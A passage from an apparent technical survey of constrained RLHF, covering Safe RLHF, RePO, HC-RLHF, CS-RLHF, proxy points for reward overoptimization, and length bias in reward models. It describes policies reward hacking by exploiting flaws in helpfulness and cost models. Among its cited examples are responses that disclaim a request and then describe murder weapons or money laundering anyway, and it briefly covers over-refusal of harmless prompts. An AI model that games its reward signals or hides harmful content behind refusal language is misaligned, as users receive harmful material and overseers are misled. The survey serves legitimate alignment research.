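Annotators first labeled each response safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime. The annotators then compared pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A thorough answer to a question about becoming a serial killer can therefore rank higher on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness. Annotators agreed more often on the separate labels (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

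The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model R with the Bradley–Terry loss. The harm comparisons train a cost model C, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Its loss for each pair has two extra terms for the safety labels:

−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ C(less harmful)),

where s₁ and s₂ are +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. These terms give zero a meaning, because they push the costs of safe responses below it and those of unsafe ones above it.

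### A price on harm that changes during training

Ideally, every response the policy could write would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0.

The constant d sets a safety margin. It was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two, so the average cost in those two rounds had to be −3 or lower.

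The Lagrangian method turns this limit into a price. Let J stand for E[C] + d, the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The policy tries to maximize E[R] − λJ, while the Lagrange multiplier λ, which can't be negative, moves in the direction that minimizes it. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the two models score them.
2. PPO updates the policy on (R − λC)/(1 + λ). Helpfulness thus has a share of 1/(1 + λ) in the training signal, and cost has the rest.
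3. The multiplier changes according to log λ(new) = log λ + αλJ, where α is a step size and a moving average of recent costs supplies J.

The weight on the harm penalty rises while average measured harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. At each step, the policy still trains on a weighted sum, so the covariance law still applies.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. Before the second and third rounds, they wrote new prompts to provoke harmful responses. The share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.1% for the original model to 2.5% after the third round. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gains correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model. The team also tried seven fixed weights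 on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adaptive method, with GPT-4 as the judge.

### Full pressure on the helpfulness score

Once the policy meets the safety limit, the adaptive weight λ on the cost can fall far enough to allow reward hacking. Suppose λ starts at 1, α is 0.04, as in the later rounds, and the average cost stays 5 points below the limit. λ drops to 0.19 after 20 updates and 0.09 after 50, which raises the helpfulness score's share of the training signal from 50% to 84% and then 92%. The policy is then mostly optimizing a single imperfect score, much as in ordinary RLHF, and can overoptimize it in the way Gao and colleagues measured. The reward models ranked only 76% to 78% of test pairs correctly, so they had errors the policy could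 exploit.

The multiplier λ also recovers slowly when it is small, because each update changes log λ in proportion to λ. If the average cost jumped to 5 points above the limit, λ would need about 50 updates to climb from 0.09 back to 1.

λ doesn't have to go all the way to zero. If more helpful responses are also more harmful, the policy drifts back toward the limit, and λ can settle at a value that holds it there. But this brake works only on flaws that raise the measured cost. Padding or flattery may raise the helpfulness score without affecting the cost at all. Of two equally harmless responses, the policy prefers the one with the higher helpfulness score, whatever the value of λ. A limit on the helpfulness score itself would act on such flaws, but a limit on harm does not.

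The third round of Safe RLHF fits this account. Most responses were already safe by then, and training mainly held harmlessness steady while helpfulness scores rose. But human judges also found the final model much more helpful than the original, so much of the gain was real. Fresh preference data and new reward models in each round probably helped. A direct test for an inflated helpfulness score would compare the score with human ratings at many points during a single run that stayed below the limit. Dai and colleagues compared only the finished models from each round, so their results can't show whether the score and human ratings diverged during training.

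### Harmful responses that the cost model passes

The cost model is also an imperfect proxy. Dai and colleagues' cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round, but only 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third.

A policy can meet a safety limit and still produce harmful responses if the cost model underestimates their cost, because training reinforces scoring errors that raise the reward. Suppose a harmful response has a helpfulness score (R) of 4 and deserves a cost (C) of 5, while a refusal has a helpfulness score of 1 and a cost of −3. With the cost weight λ at 0.5, R − λC is 1.5 for the harmful response and 2.5 for the refusal, so the policy learns to refuse. If the cost model mistakenly gives the harmful response a cost of −1, its total becomes 4.5 and the policy learns to write it. The average measured cost stays below the limit, so λ doesn't rise. A higher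 λ would not reliably help, because it also strengthens the incentive to find responses whose cost the model underestimates.

Some published responses look like the result of such a search. When testers asked the first-round Safe RLHF model about the ideal murder weapon, it said it couldn't answer, discussed suitable weapons anyway, and then repeated that it couldn't answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) shows a Safe RLHF response that condemns money laundering and then outlines a way to do it. Responses like these could score well on helpfulness because of the information and receive a low cost because of the disapproving language. Dai and colleagues, however, describe partly harmful refusals as an intermediate stage in improving helpfulness and harmlessness. They don't report the cost of the murder-weapon response, so we can't tell whether the cost model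 scored it too low.

### Safe responses that offset unsafe ones

A policy can also meet the limit while writing responses that the cost model correctly scores as unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In its example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe.

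The policy can also lower the average cost without fixing unsafe responses. Making the first response even more cautious, so that its cost falls to −15, lowers the average as much as completely repairing the second. If extra caution on harmless prompts is easier to learn, the policy may become too restrictive on those prompts and stay unsafe on others.

The remedy is to replace every negative cost with zero before averaging. In the example, the rectified costs are 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 reveals the violation. The rectified average can be zero only if no response has a positive cost.

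Peng and colleagues built this into an algorithm called RePO. For responses with a cost of zero or less, it optimizes helpfulness alone. For responses with a positive cost, it optimizes (R − λC)/(1 + λ), as Safe RLHF does. The multiplier λ grows with the average rectified cost, up to a cap, and never falls.

To isolate the effect, the team chose three sets of prompts on which Alpaca's average cost started above, near or below the limit. In the set that started below it, nearly half the responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF did not improve safety further there, because the average cost was already below the limit. Toward the end of training, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with RePO.

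The finished models show the same weakness. In the table below, the first three measures come from the reward and cost models used in training. The last comes from GPT-4o, which was not used in training, and covers 100 prompts from the same test set. SACPO trains directly on preference pairs.

| Model | Training | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
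|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 48% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 81% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 69% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 94% |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 37% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 73% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 35% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 86% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost almost 7 points below the limit, but 23% of its responses exceeded the limit. RePO reduced that share to less than 9%. RePO's lead over Safe RLHF was larger on a broader set of about 500 prompts, where GPT-4o judged 72.0% of the Alpaca responses safe after RePO and 51.2% after Safe RLHF.

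The helpfulness score fell on both models with Safe RLHF, so the table doesn't show the other predicted failure, in which that score rises sharply once the policy meets the limit. But the Llama run wasn't a fair test, because Peng and colleagues kept λ between 1 and 80. Cost therefore made up at least half of the training signal even when average cost was far below the limit, which may explain both the very low average and the loss of helpfulness.

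The last two columns don't prove that the policies exploited the cost model, either. The cost model was stricter than GPT-4o on responses from Alpaca, the policy before training, and almost 10 points more lenient on responses from the policy after Safe RLHF. Exploitation would produce that reversal. But SACPO, which doesn't train on cost scores, has gaps of 12 and 19 points, while RePO, which does, has gaps of only 2 and 5. With 100 prompts, differences of a few points could be chance.

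RePO does not correct flaws in the helpfulness score. At any value of λ, it optimizes that score at full strength, flaws included, on every response that the cost model passes. Peng and colleagues warn that a policy can overfit both models and write meaningless text that scores well, and they scaled the helpfulness signal down to 0.1 or 0.05 of its size to prevent this. The gain of 1.01 in the table comes from the same reward model that was used to train the policy. GPT-4o preferred RePO's responses to the original Alpaca's in 68% of comparisons and the original's in 8%, but its instructions put harmlessness first and also asked it to rate the level of detail, which could favor padding. When asked for a baseball player's home address, the Safe RLHF model refused in one sentence and the RePO model in ten, ending with a disclaimer about machine-generated text. This is only one example, but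 if the RePO model does tend to pad its responses, these measurements could miss it.

### More confidence in the same average

Even the average is only an estimate, because developers calculate it from a sample of prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this source of error. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains under a stricter limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the costs to their average. It then tests the finished model on m prompts that it kept out of training. The model passes if

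average cost + t × (standard deviation of the costs)/√m

is no higher than the limit, where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the chosen confidence level. If the model fails, the algorithm returns no model at all. At 90% confidence, the chance of returning a model whose true average exceeds the limit is at most 10%, as long as the sample average is roughly normal and users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test.

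The team checked this with 30 training runs on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and none returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 runs would be only about 4%, so the result supports the guarantee. The team also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but the team did only one run per method at each limit. The tighter limit did not seem to make responses less useful. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time.

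A model can easily pass this test through safety compensation. Suppose half of its responses have a cost of −10 and the other half have a cost of 5. The average is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. With 4,000 test prompts and 90% confidence, the upper bound is −2.5 + 1.28 × 7.5/√4,000, or about −2.35. The model passes a limit of zero even though half of its responses are unsafe, and testing more prompts would only lower the bound further toward −2.5.

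### A multiplier that won't settle

Adapting λ creates another problem, because λ and the policy can oscillate. A high λ makes the policy safer, so the average safety cost drops and λ falls. The policy then becomes riskier, the cost rises, and λ goes up again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) analyzes this cycle.

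In the simplest case, one player changes x to raise the product axy while another changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both take steps of size α at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²a²), which is greater than 1, so they spiral outward. When αa is 0.1, the distance grows by about 64% in 100 steps. Even in better-behaved problems, standard theory often guarantees only that the average of the policies during training approaches the solution. But developers deploy the last policy, which may be at a bad point in the cycle.

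The proposed fix extrapolates the trend by updating λ with 2g(t) − g(t−1), whereas the ordinary method uses only the latest measurement, g(t). If the average cost was 4 points over the limit in the previous batch and is 3 over in this one, λ is updated as if the cost were already down to 2 over. Li, Ju and Shroff prove that with exact updates the last policy approaches the optimum at a geometric rate. With a real network, it reaches a region around the optimum whose size depends on the errors in the updates.

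They also trained Alpaca with Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models. They set the step size for λ to 0.5, more than ten times Dai and colleagues' values, to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic method ended with higher helpfulness and safety scores, but those scores came from the same reward and cost models used in training. The experiment therefore shows steadier optimization of the proxies, which can include steadier exploitation of their flaws.

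Pandit and colleagues avoid the chase by fixing λ. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximizes

E[R] − λ × max(E[C] − d, 0), where d is now the limit itself.

They prove that if rewards never exceed R_max in size, a λ of R_max/ε keeps the best policy's average cost within ε of the limit. The proof works only if rewards are never negative. If they range from −R_max to R_max, the same argument needs twice that λ. In practice, they chose λ by experiment. On jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), a λ that varied between 3 and 10 left many responses above the safety threshold. A fixed λ of 30 brought every response below it but gave many of them low helpfulness scores.

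This penalty also disappears once the average meets the limit, so the policy then trains on helpfulness alone, subject only to the usual KL penalty. CS-RLHF makes this change immediately, whereas Safe RLHF makes it gradually. CS-RLHF also averages the costs before rectifying them, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. Its costs run only from 0 to 1, which limits how much any one safe response can offset. With a limit of 0.5, however, half the responses could still have a cost of 1 if the rest had a cost of 0. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective doesn't protect individual responses. To address this, they add best-of-10 sampling with a separate penalty on each candidate, which raised the share of safe responses to more than 90%, compared with about 60% for Safe RLHF.

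The four methods thus repair different parts of the original design:

| Method | Unsafe responses hidden by the average | Unstable λ | Errors in the learned scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePO | Yes, penalizes each response with a positive cost | Partly, since λ only rises and has a cap | No |
| HC-RLHF | No, only tests the average more strictly | No | No |
| CS-RLHF | Only with best-of-n sampling | Yes, λ is fixed | Partly, with a new cost model |
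| Optimistic updates | No | Yes | No |

### When the cost score is wrong

All these methods require a threshold between safe and unsafe, which comparisons between responses can't establish. Bradley–Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt, and Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that this constant shifts the average relative to a fixed limit. If a cost model lowered all its scores by 6, the costs in Peng and colleagues' example would become −16 and −1. Both responses would then count as safe, and even the rectified average would be zero.

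Safe RLHF uses human safety labels to set the zero point of its cost scale. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, so its guarantee is for a limit with no fixed connection to what annotators would call unsafe. One alternative is to require the average cost to fall by a set amount from the starting model's average. This cancels out the unknown constants that comparisons leave in the costs, but an unsafe model may still be unsafe after a large improvement.

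Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can distort the scores even when labels are present, but this doesn't follow from the loss that Dai and colleagues published. Suppose one safe response has a cost of −0.9, and annotators repeatedly judge a second safe response slightly more harmful. Pandit and colleagues calculate that with five responses per prompt, the comparisons outweigh the labels two to one. The best-fitting cost for the second response would then be about 0.1, on the unsafe side of zero. But Dai and colleagues' loss includes both labels in every pair, so labels and comparisons carry equal weight, and the best fit is half the first response's cost, or −0.45, which is still safe.

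The measured errors are more worrying but hard to interpret. Pandit and colleagues had the Safe RLHF model answer 1,000 prompts. Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 94 of the responses as safe, while human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the cost model classified 90.6% of a Safe RLHF model's responses as safe. The prompts were different, but a gap this large suggests that the two teams also used different versions of the cost model or applied it differently.

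CS-RLHF's own cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe. It approved 786 of the same 1,000 responses, and reviewers judged 72 of those (9.2%) unsafe. The Safe RLHF cost model approved 94, and reviewers judged 8 of those (8.5%) unsafe. The new model wrongly flags far fewer safe responses, but its approvals are no more reliable, and a policy can exploit the responses it wrongly approves. In 1,172 human comparisons, CS-RLHF's response was judged more harmless 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times. The team changed the cost model and the penalty together, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped.

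False alarms also matter because they teach a policy to refuse harmless requests. Pandit and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a benchmark that includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words. Human reviewers judged that the Safe RLHF model answered 221 of them properly and the CS-RLHF model 225, so both failed on roughly one in ten. This modest rate is another reason to doubt that Safe RLHF's cost model rejects nine responses out of ten.

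Latham and Moharrami take a more general approach to errors in the scores by calculating how large they could be. Their constraint is a minimum average reward for a protected group, which is mathematically equivalent to a maximum average cost. They use the number and variety of the comparisons to derive a bound b on the difference between the average learned reward and the average true reward. If the learned average exceeds the minimum by at least b, the true average also meets the minimum with high probability. The bound applies to policies chosen after seeing the data, so it still holds when optimization favors policies that exploit errors in the scores. It is larger where the comparisons provide little information about the kinds of responses the policy writes.

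This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The true scores must be a linear function of known features. The bound does not automatically hold for reward models that learn their features during training, as most do. If the assumed form is wrong, some error may remain no matter how many preferences developers collect. The guarantee again covers only the average, so a policy could satisfy it and still give some users harmful responses.

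## When does each attribute score stop tracking quality?

A limit on harm still lets the policy push its other scores as high as possible. Developers could limit those scores too, but they would need to know how high each can rise before quality starts to fall. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this value the proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, which was, to their knowledge, the first study of overoptimization with a combined reward.

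Developers can stop training on a single reward when quality peaks, but with several rewards, one score may pass its proxy point while raising another would still improve quality. Any stopping time is therefore a compromise. Fixed weights are also a problem because the best weights depend on how long training lasts. Moskovitz and colleagues instead try to bring each score to its own proxy point and hold it there.

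### Two rewards and a stand-in for quality

The team trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of conversations from DailyDialog, a dataset of human conversations. Two rewards compared the model's line with the one in the dataset. METEOR measures overlap in wording and gives credit for synonyms. The intent reward uses a classifier that sorts lines into categories such as questions and statements of information. The reward is 1 if the two lines fall into the same category and 0 otherwise.

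The gold reward was an average of six other automatic metrics, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Three measured overlap with the human line, two measured the variety of three-word sequences, and one was the length of the longest reply.

For this gold reward, Moskovitz and colleagues chose metrics that would rise and then fall as training raised METEOR or intent, and they did not try to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore test whether a method copes with overoptimization, but it cannot show how often combined rewards cause it. Length also makes up a sixth of the gold reward, so replies can score higher just for being longer.

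### Finding the proxy points

The team trained five policies on METEOR alone and five on intent alone, without a KL penalty. The gold reward rose and then fell in both cases, and its peak marked the proxy point for that reward.

To find the best pair of values, they then pooled the measurements from all ten runs and fitted a degree-10 polynomial that predicts the gold reward from the two scores. After masking regions with few measurements, they took the highest remaining point on the fitted surface, which was 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. This pair differed from the two separate proxy points.

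Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards. An invented example shows how this could work. Let a and b be the gains in two scores since the start of training, and suppose that true quality is

a(2 − a) + b(2 − b),

which is highest when both gains equal 1. Now train on the first score alone, and suppose that b changes by c points for every point of a. Quality along this path peaks at

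a = (1 + c)/(1 + c²).

If b doesn't move, the peak is at 1, the correct value. If b rises half as fast as a, the peak moves to 1.2, because the improvement in b offsets the first losses from pushing a too far. If b falls half as fast as a rises, the peak moves to 0.4, because the damage to b soon outweighs the benefit of a. Stopping both scores at 0.4 would give a quality of 1.28, although 2 is possible. In this example, correlation shifts the separate proxy points but not the joint one.

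The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, since the team never varied the correlation. The fitted surface may also be inaccurate. A full polynomial of degree 10 in two variables has 66 coefficients, and the data came from runs that each optimized only one of the two rewards. None of those runs reached the predicted best point.

### Floors, ceilings and exact targets

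After finding the joint proxy point, Moskovitz and colleagues compared several ways of using it. Three of these methods, µ-PPO, All-PPO and ξ-PPO, give each reward a Lagrange multiplier that adapts during training, as Safe RLHF does for cost.

| Method | What training maximizes | Role of the proxy points |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards, with a KL penalty | None |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of the scores to the proxy points, with fixed weights | Targets |
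| µ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Floors |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards, with a KL penalty | Ceilings |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Exact targets |

In µ-PPO and ξ-PPO, the main objective is to keep KL divergence from the starting model low. Many policies could reach the same two scores, so training needs some way to choose among them. Gao and colleagues had compared KL divergence to a resource that a policy uses to gain reward. On that view, the best policy is the one that reaches the proxy points with the least KL divergence. Without the floors or targets, the best policy would be the unchanged starting model.

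With two rewards, µ-PPO updates the policy on

(2 − w₁ − w₂) A_KL + w₁A₁ + w₂A₂.

Each advantage A measures how much better than expected a word choice is for that objective. The weights w₁ and w₂ come from the multipliers and stay between 0 and 1. When both scores are far below their floors, both weights approach 1 and the KL term vanishes. When both scores are well above their floors, the weights approach 0 and training only keeps the policy close to the starting model.

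A floor doesn't stop a score from going past its proxy point. A weight of 0 removes the reward for raising METEOR further, but it doesn't penalize a higher METEOR. If training on intent also raises METEOR, only the KL term limits the increase. In ξ-PPO the weights can range from −1 to 1, so a score above its target is penalized and training pushes it back down.

All-PPO's ceilings seem closest to the original idea, but the method has to maximize the same scores it limits. The team shows one run in which the multipliers and scores swung back and forth. Averaging over several runs can hide such swings.

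### How well the constraints worked

µ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the highest gold rewards, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. All-PPO did less well, probably because of its instability. The comparison gave ordinary PPO a fair chance, since the team chose its weights from ten trial runs, the same number that they used to find the proxy points.

The scores mostly met their constraints. ξ-PPO came close to both targets, and All-PPO stayed below its ceilings. With µ-PPO, the intent score kept rising past its proxy point, which a floor allows. The paper suggests this may explain µ-PPO's slightly lower final result.

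The team also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times the 128,000 steps they had tuned them for, and ξ-PPO was more stable. PPO's fixed weights keep rewarding higher scores throughout training, whereas ξ-PPO provides no incentive to go beyond its targets.

Changing both targets by 10% in either direction gave worse results. Lowering them to about 0.21 for METEOR and 0.43 for intent made the gold reward rise faster at first but level off lower. Raising them to about 0.25 and 0.53 can put them out of reach. If the scores can't reach their targets, the update rule keeps the weights near 1, the KL penalty disappears, and ξ-PPO becomes ordinary reward maximization. The joint proxy point also worked better than the two separate ones, which is the best evidence in the study that developers should measure the rewards together.

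All these comparisons used the same gold reward that was used to locate the proxy points. They show that the method can optimize this measure, but an independent measure of quality might rank the methods differently.

### Searching for the targets during training

Ten preliminary runs would take a lot of compute with a large model, so Moskovitz and colleagues tried to find the proxy points within a single run. They used the Nelder–Mead method, a 1965 search procedure that works without gradients.

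With two rewards, the search keeps three pairs of targets, which form a triangle. It works as follows:

1. ξ-PPO trains the policy toward each pair, and the gold reward grades the result.
2. The search drops the worst pair and tries a new one on the opposite side of the triangle.
3. If the new pair does well, the search may go further in that direction. If it does badly, the search tries a point closer in or shrinks the triangle.

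The starting targets were close to the untrained policy's scores, because random targets often could not be reached together. The search also dropped any pair that took more than an eighth of the total training steps.

The whole search took 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten trial runs and a final run of the standard length. It still gave a strong gold reward, although in one example it settled on a local peak of the fitted surface rather than the highest one. The team cautions that the range of achievable targets was small, so the first triangle may already have contained a good pair.

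Reusing one policy throughout the search carries another risk, because overoptimized policies seldom recovered in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. ξ-PPO can bring a score down to a lower target, but it may not restore the lost quality. The gold reward for a pair of targets may therefore depend partly on which pairs the search tried before.

In the version published in 2024, Moskovitz and colleagues added BLEU as a third reward. Over three runs, the search beat PPO with a third of the total training steps, even though PPO had 15 trial runs for choosing its weights. BLEU was also one of the six metrics in the original gold reward. Unless the team removed it from the gold reward, both methods trained directly on part of the measure used to evaluate them.

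### A proxy point belongs to a policy as well as a reward

Matching the intended type of reply does not necessarily become harmful above an intent score of 0.48. A policy that reproduced the human lines exactly would score 1 on intent and close to 1 on METEOR, far above both proxy points. It would also get the highest possible overlap scores, which make up half of the gold reward.

The gold reward therefore fell because of how GPT-2 raised its scores, perhaps by relying on a narrow set of safe replies, and not because high scores were themselves a problem. A more capable model might reach the same scores in a better way, and a ceiling that suited GPT-2 would then hold it back. Developers would probably need to measure proxy points again after changing the model, the prompts or the training method.

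The targets, like safety limits, also apply only to averages. Since the intent reward is either 0 or 1, a target of 0.48 means that 48% of replies should match the human line's category. Any 48% will satisfy the constraint, regardless of their quality.

Finding proxy points requires some measure of true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that developers could pause training occasionally to collect ratings from humans or another AI system. But developers who can collect such ratings could also use them to pick the best checkpoint from an ordinary run, or to retrain the reward models. The team didn't compare its method with either alternative, so the study doesn't show that finding proxy points is the best use of the ratings.

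### A later test with a learned reward

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave ξ-PPO a harder test on a larger model, using it as one of the baselines for a new method. The policy was the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, and the proxy reward was a learned preference model with 774 million, 1.1 billion or 2.7 billion parameters. A separate 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold reward and labeled the proxy's training data.

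To find the proxy point, the team ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, noted the proxy reward at which the gold reward began to fall, and used the most cautious estimate. ξ-PPO then held the proxy reward near this value, as intended, but the gold reward kept changing. Training was also unstable, and response length varied more unpredictably than with any other method tested.

This is a serious problem for the basic idea, because it means that policies with the same proxy reward can differ in quality. The team's other measurements suggest that the difference can come from unsupported responses, which contain a word choice that was very unlikely in the reward model's training data. The smaller reward models could misrank these responses without the average score revealing it. In one set of runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses but only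 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. Unsupported responses became more common as ordinary PPO continued, so a policy's quality could fall while overestimated scores kept its average proxy reward the same.

The new method, BSPO, restricts where the reward comes from without limiting its size. The reward model also learns to predict the next token in its training data. During reinforcement learning, any token with a predicted probability below 0.0001 gets a very low estimate of future reward, so the policy learns to avoid it. With BSPO, the proxy and gold rewards rose together for all three sizes of reward model. In a separate test judged by GPT-4o, the final BSPO model won 61.5% of comparisons with the starting model, while the final PPO model won 46.8%. That test did not include ξ-PPO.

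The comparison does not rule out proxy points. Dai, Chen and colleagues ran their own version of ξ-PPO, with large batches and therefore few updates. They found that the original method of bounding the multipliers reacted too slowly, so they clipped them at −1 and 1 instead. These settings may have caused some of the instability. The experiment also used only one reward, so it does not test whether a joint proxy point works better than separate ones. They leave extending BSPO to several rewards for future work.

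### Two learned rewards, but no gold reward

In *L3Ms*, Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024) used two learned attribute rewards, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to follow instructions while keeping the average of each reward above a chosen floor. They compared a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows steeply as an average approaches its floor, with the adaptive multipliers used by Moskovitz and colleagues and by Safe RLHF.

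The barrier sets the weight on each reward directly from the score's distance above the floor. With k rewards and a sharpness setting m, the weight is

m / (k × max(distance, m²)).

For two rewards and m = 0.1, a score one point above its floor gets a weight of 0.05, while a score at or below its floor gets a weight of 5. Training gradually lowers m, which concentrates the weight on scores close to their floors.

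Both methods met the floors, but the adaptive multipliers pushed the scores further above them than necessary and were very sensitive to the learning rate. They also fitted the instruction data slightly less well. With both floors at 3, their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 0.822, compared with 0.814 for the barrier. The overshoot matters because, if the floors had been proxy points, both rewards would have ended up beyond them, as intent did with µ-PPO.

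A floor and a ceiling together can prevent this. In another experiment, Dhillon and colleagues required an average response length between 75 and 87.5 tokens, and the model averaged 82.9. However, token counts measure length exactly, and the helpfulness and harmlessness floors were levels a user might want. The team had no gold reward, so they could not check whether any score had stopped tracking quality.

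The unstable multipliers may be the easiest part to fix, for example with Li, Ju and Shroff's optimistic updates. But the constraints in that method are minimum scores, so it would make a score approach its minimum more steadily without preventing it from rising past that minimum.

### Reducing the pressure without knowing the proxy point

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the weights without fixed targets, using only statistics of the rewards themselves. Their method, AMRP, gives a reward more weight if its average is lower than the others', if it varies a lot, or if it has stopped improving, and less weight if it is already high and stable.

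Tests of AMRP on mathematics problems used rewards for accuracy, format and length. With equal fixed weights, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 within five training steps, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. On a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, average accuracy over three benchmarks was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% with AMRP. However, correct formatting was less frequent with AMRP than with fixed weights, at 70.2% compared with 94.4%.

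AMRP needs no gold reward, so it takes far fewer resources than finding proxy points. But an attribute can score high without being exploited, or score low and still be unreliable. If a learned correctness score is low because the reward model is poor, AMRP gives that score more weight, which increases the incentive to exploit the model's errors. This problem could not arise in the mathematics experiment because rules checked the answers.

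Developers who have an outside measure of quality can also use it just to stop bad runs. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that monitors scores on downstream evaluations and stops a run when they indicate overoptimization. In simulations that mixed healthy and reward-hacking runs, 98% of its alarms were correct, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy runs. But it stops the whole run, so it can't hold back one attribute while the others continue to improve.

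## How does length get into scores meant to measure quality?

Proxy points, adaptive weights and safety limits all depend on each score mainly measuring its own attribute, but length can raise several scores at once. Annotators choose longer answers somewhat more often, and reward models trained on those choices learn to use length as a shortcut for quality. When one annotator rates several attributes, an overall impression of the answer can affect every rating. Reward heads on a shared network also reuse the same features, including any that track length.

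### From a slight preference to a strong shortcut

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the longer of two answers won in three preference datasets. They also trained a reward model on each dataset and measured the correlation between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer answer wins | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of reward with length |
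|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human judgments of answers to general questions | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Votes on answers to technical questions | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Replies that a model wrote to be good or bad on purpose | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Of the datasets compared, WebGPT had the weakest preference for longer answers, but the reward model trained on it gave scores that correlated most strongly with length. On WebGPT, a reward model that could detect only which answer was longer would do best by scoring that answer 0.23 points higher, which corresponds to a 55.7% chance that it is preferred. This lowers the average Bradley–Terry loss only from 0.693 to 0.687. But length is easy to detect in every pair, while spotting a factual error takes knowledge and helps with only some pairs.

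The model's behavior during training fits this explanation. On most pairs, the reward model's scores for the two answers stayed close. When it ranked a pair confidently, it usually favored the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer was the preferred one. A small set of easy pairs may therefore have strongly influenced what the model learned.

Singhal and colleagues also balanced the data, removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the correlation with length fell to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, so the reward model had learned little else that was useful. Balancing worked better on Stack, where the correlation was −0.09 and accuracy was 61.9%. A policy trained with the balanced Stack reward model wrote shorter answers than before training and still won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy.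 On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation (0.62), so an uneven count of long and short winners is not the only cause of the correlation with length.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, present a causal diagram in which length affects an annotator's choice both directly and through the content of the answer. If annotators favor length for its own sake, collecting more preferences of the same kind doesn't remove that bias and only gives a more precise estimate of it.

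### One impression, several ratings

Separate ratings are meant to keep wordiness apart from quality, but an annotator's overall judgment can influence ratings of individual qualities, which is called the halo effect. *HelpSteer2* and its predecessor, described in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), show how closely such ratings can correlate. In both datasets, each annotator rated a response on all five attributes. The table gives each measure's correlation with helpfulness.

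| Measure | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
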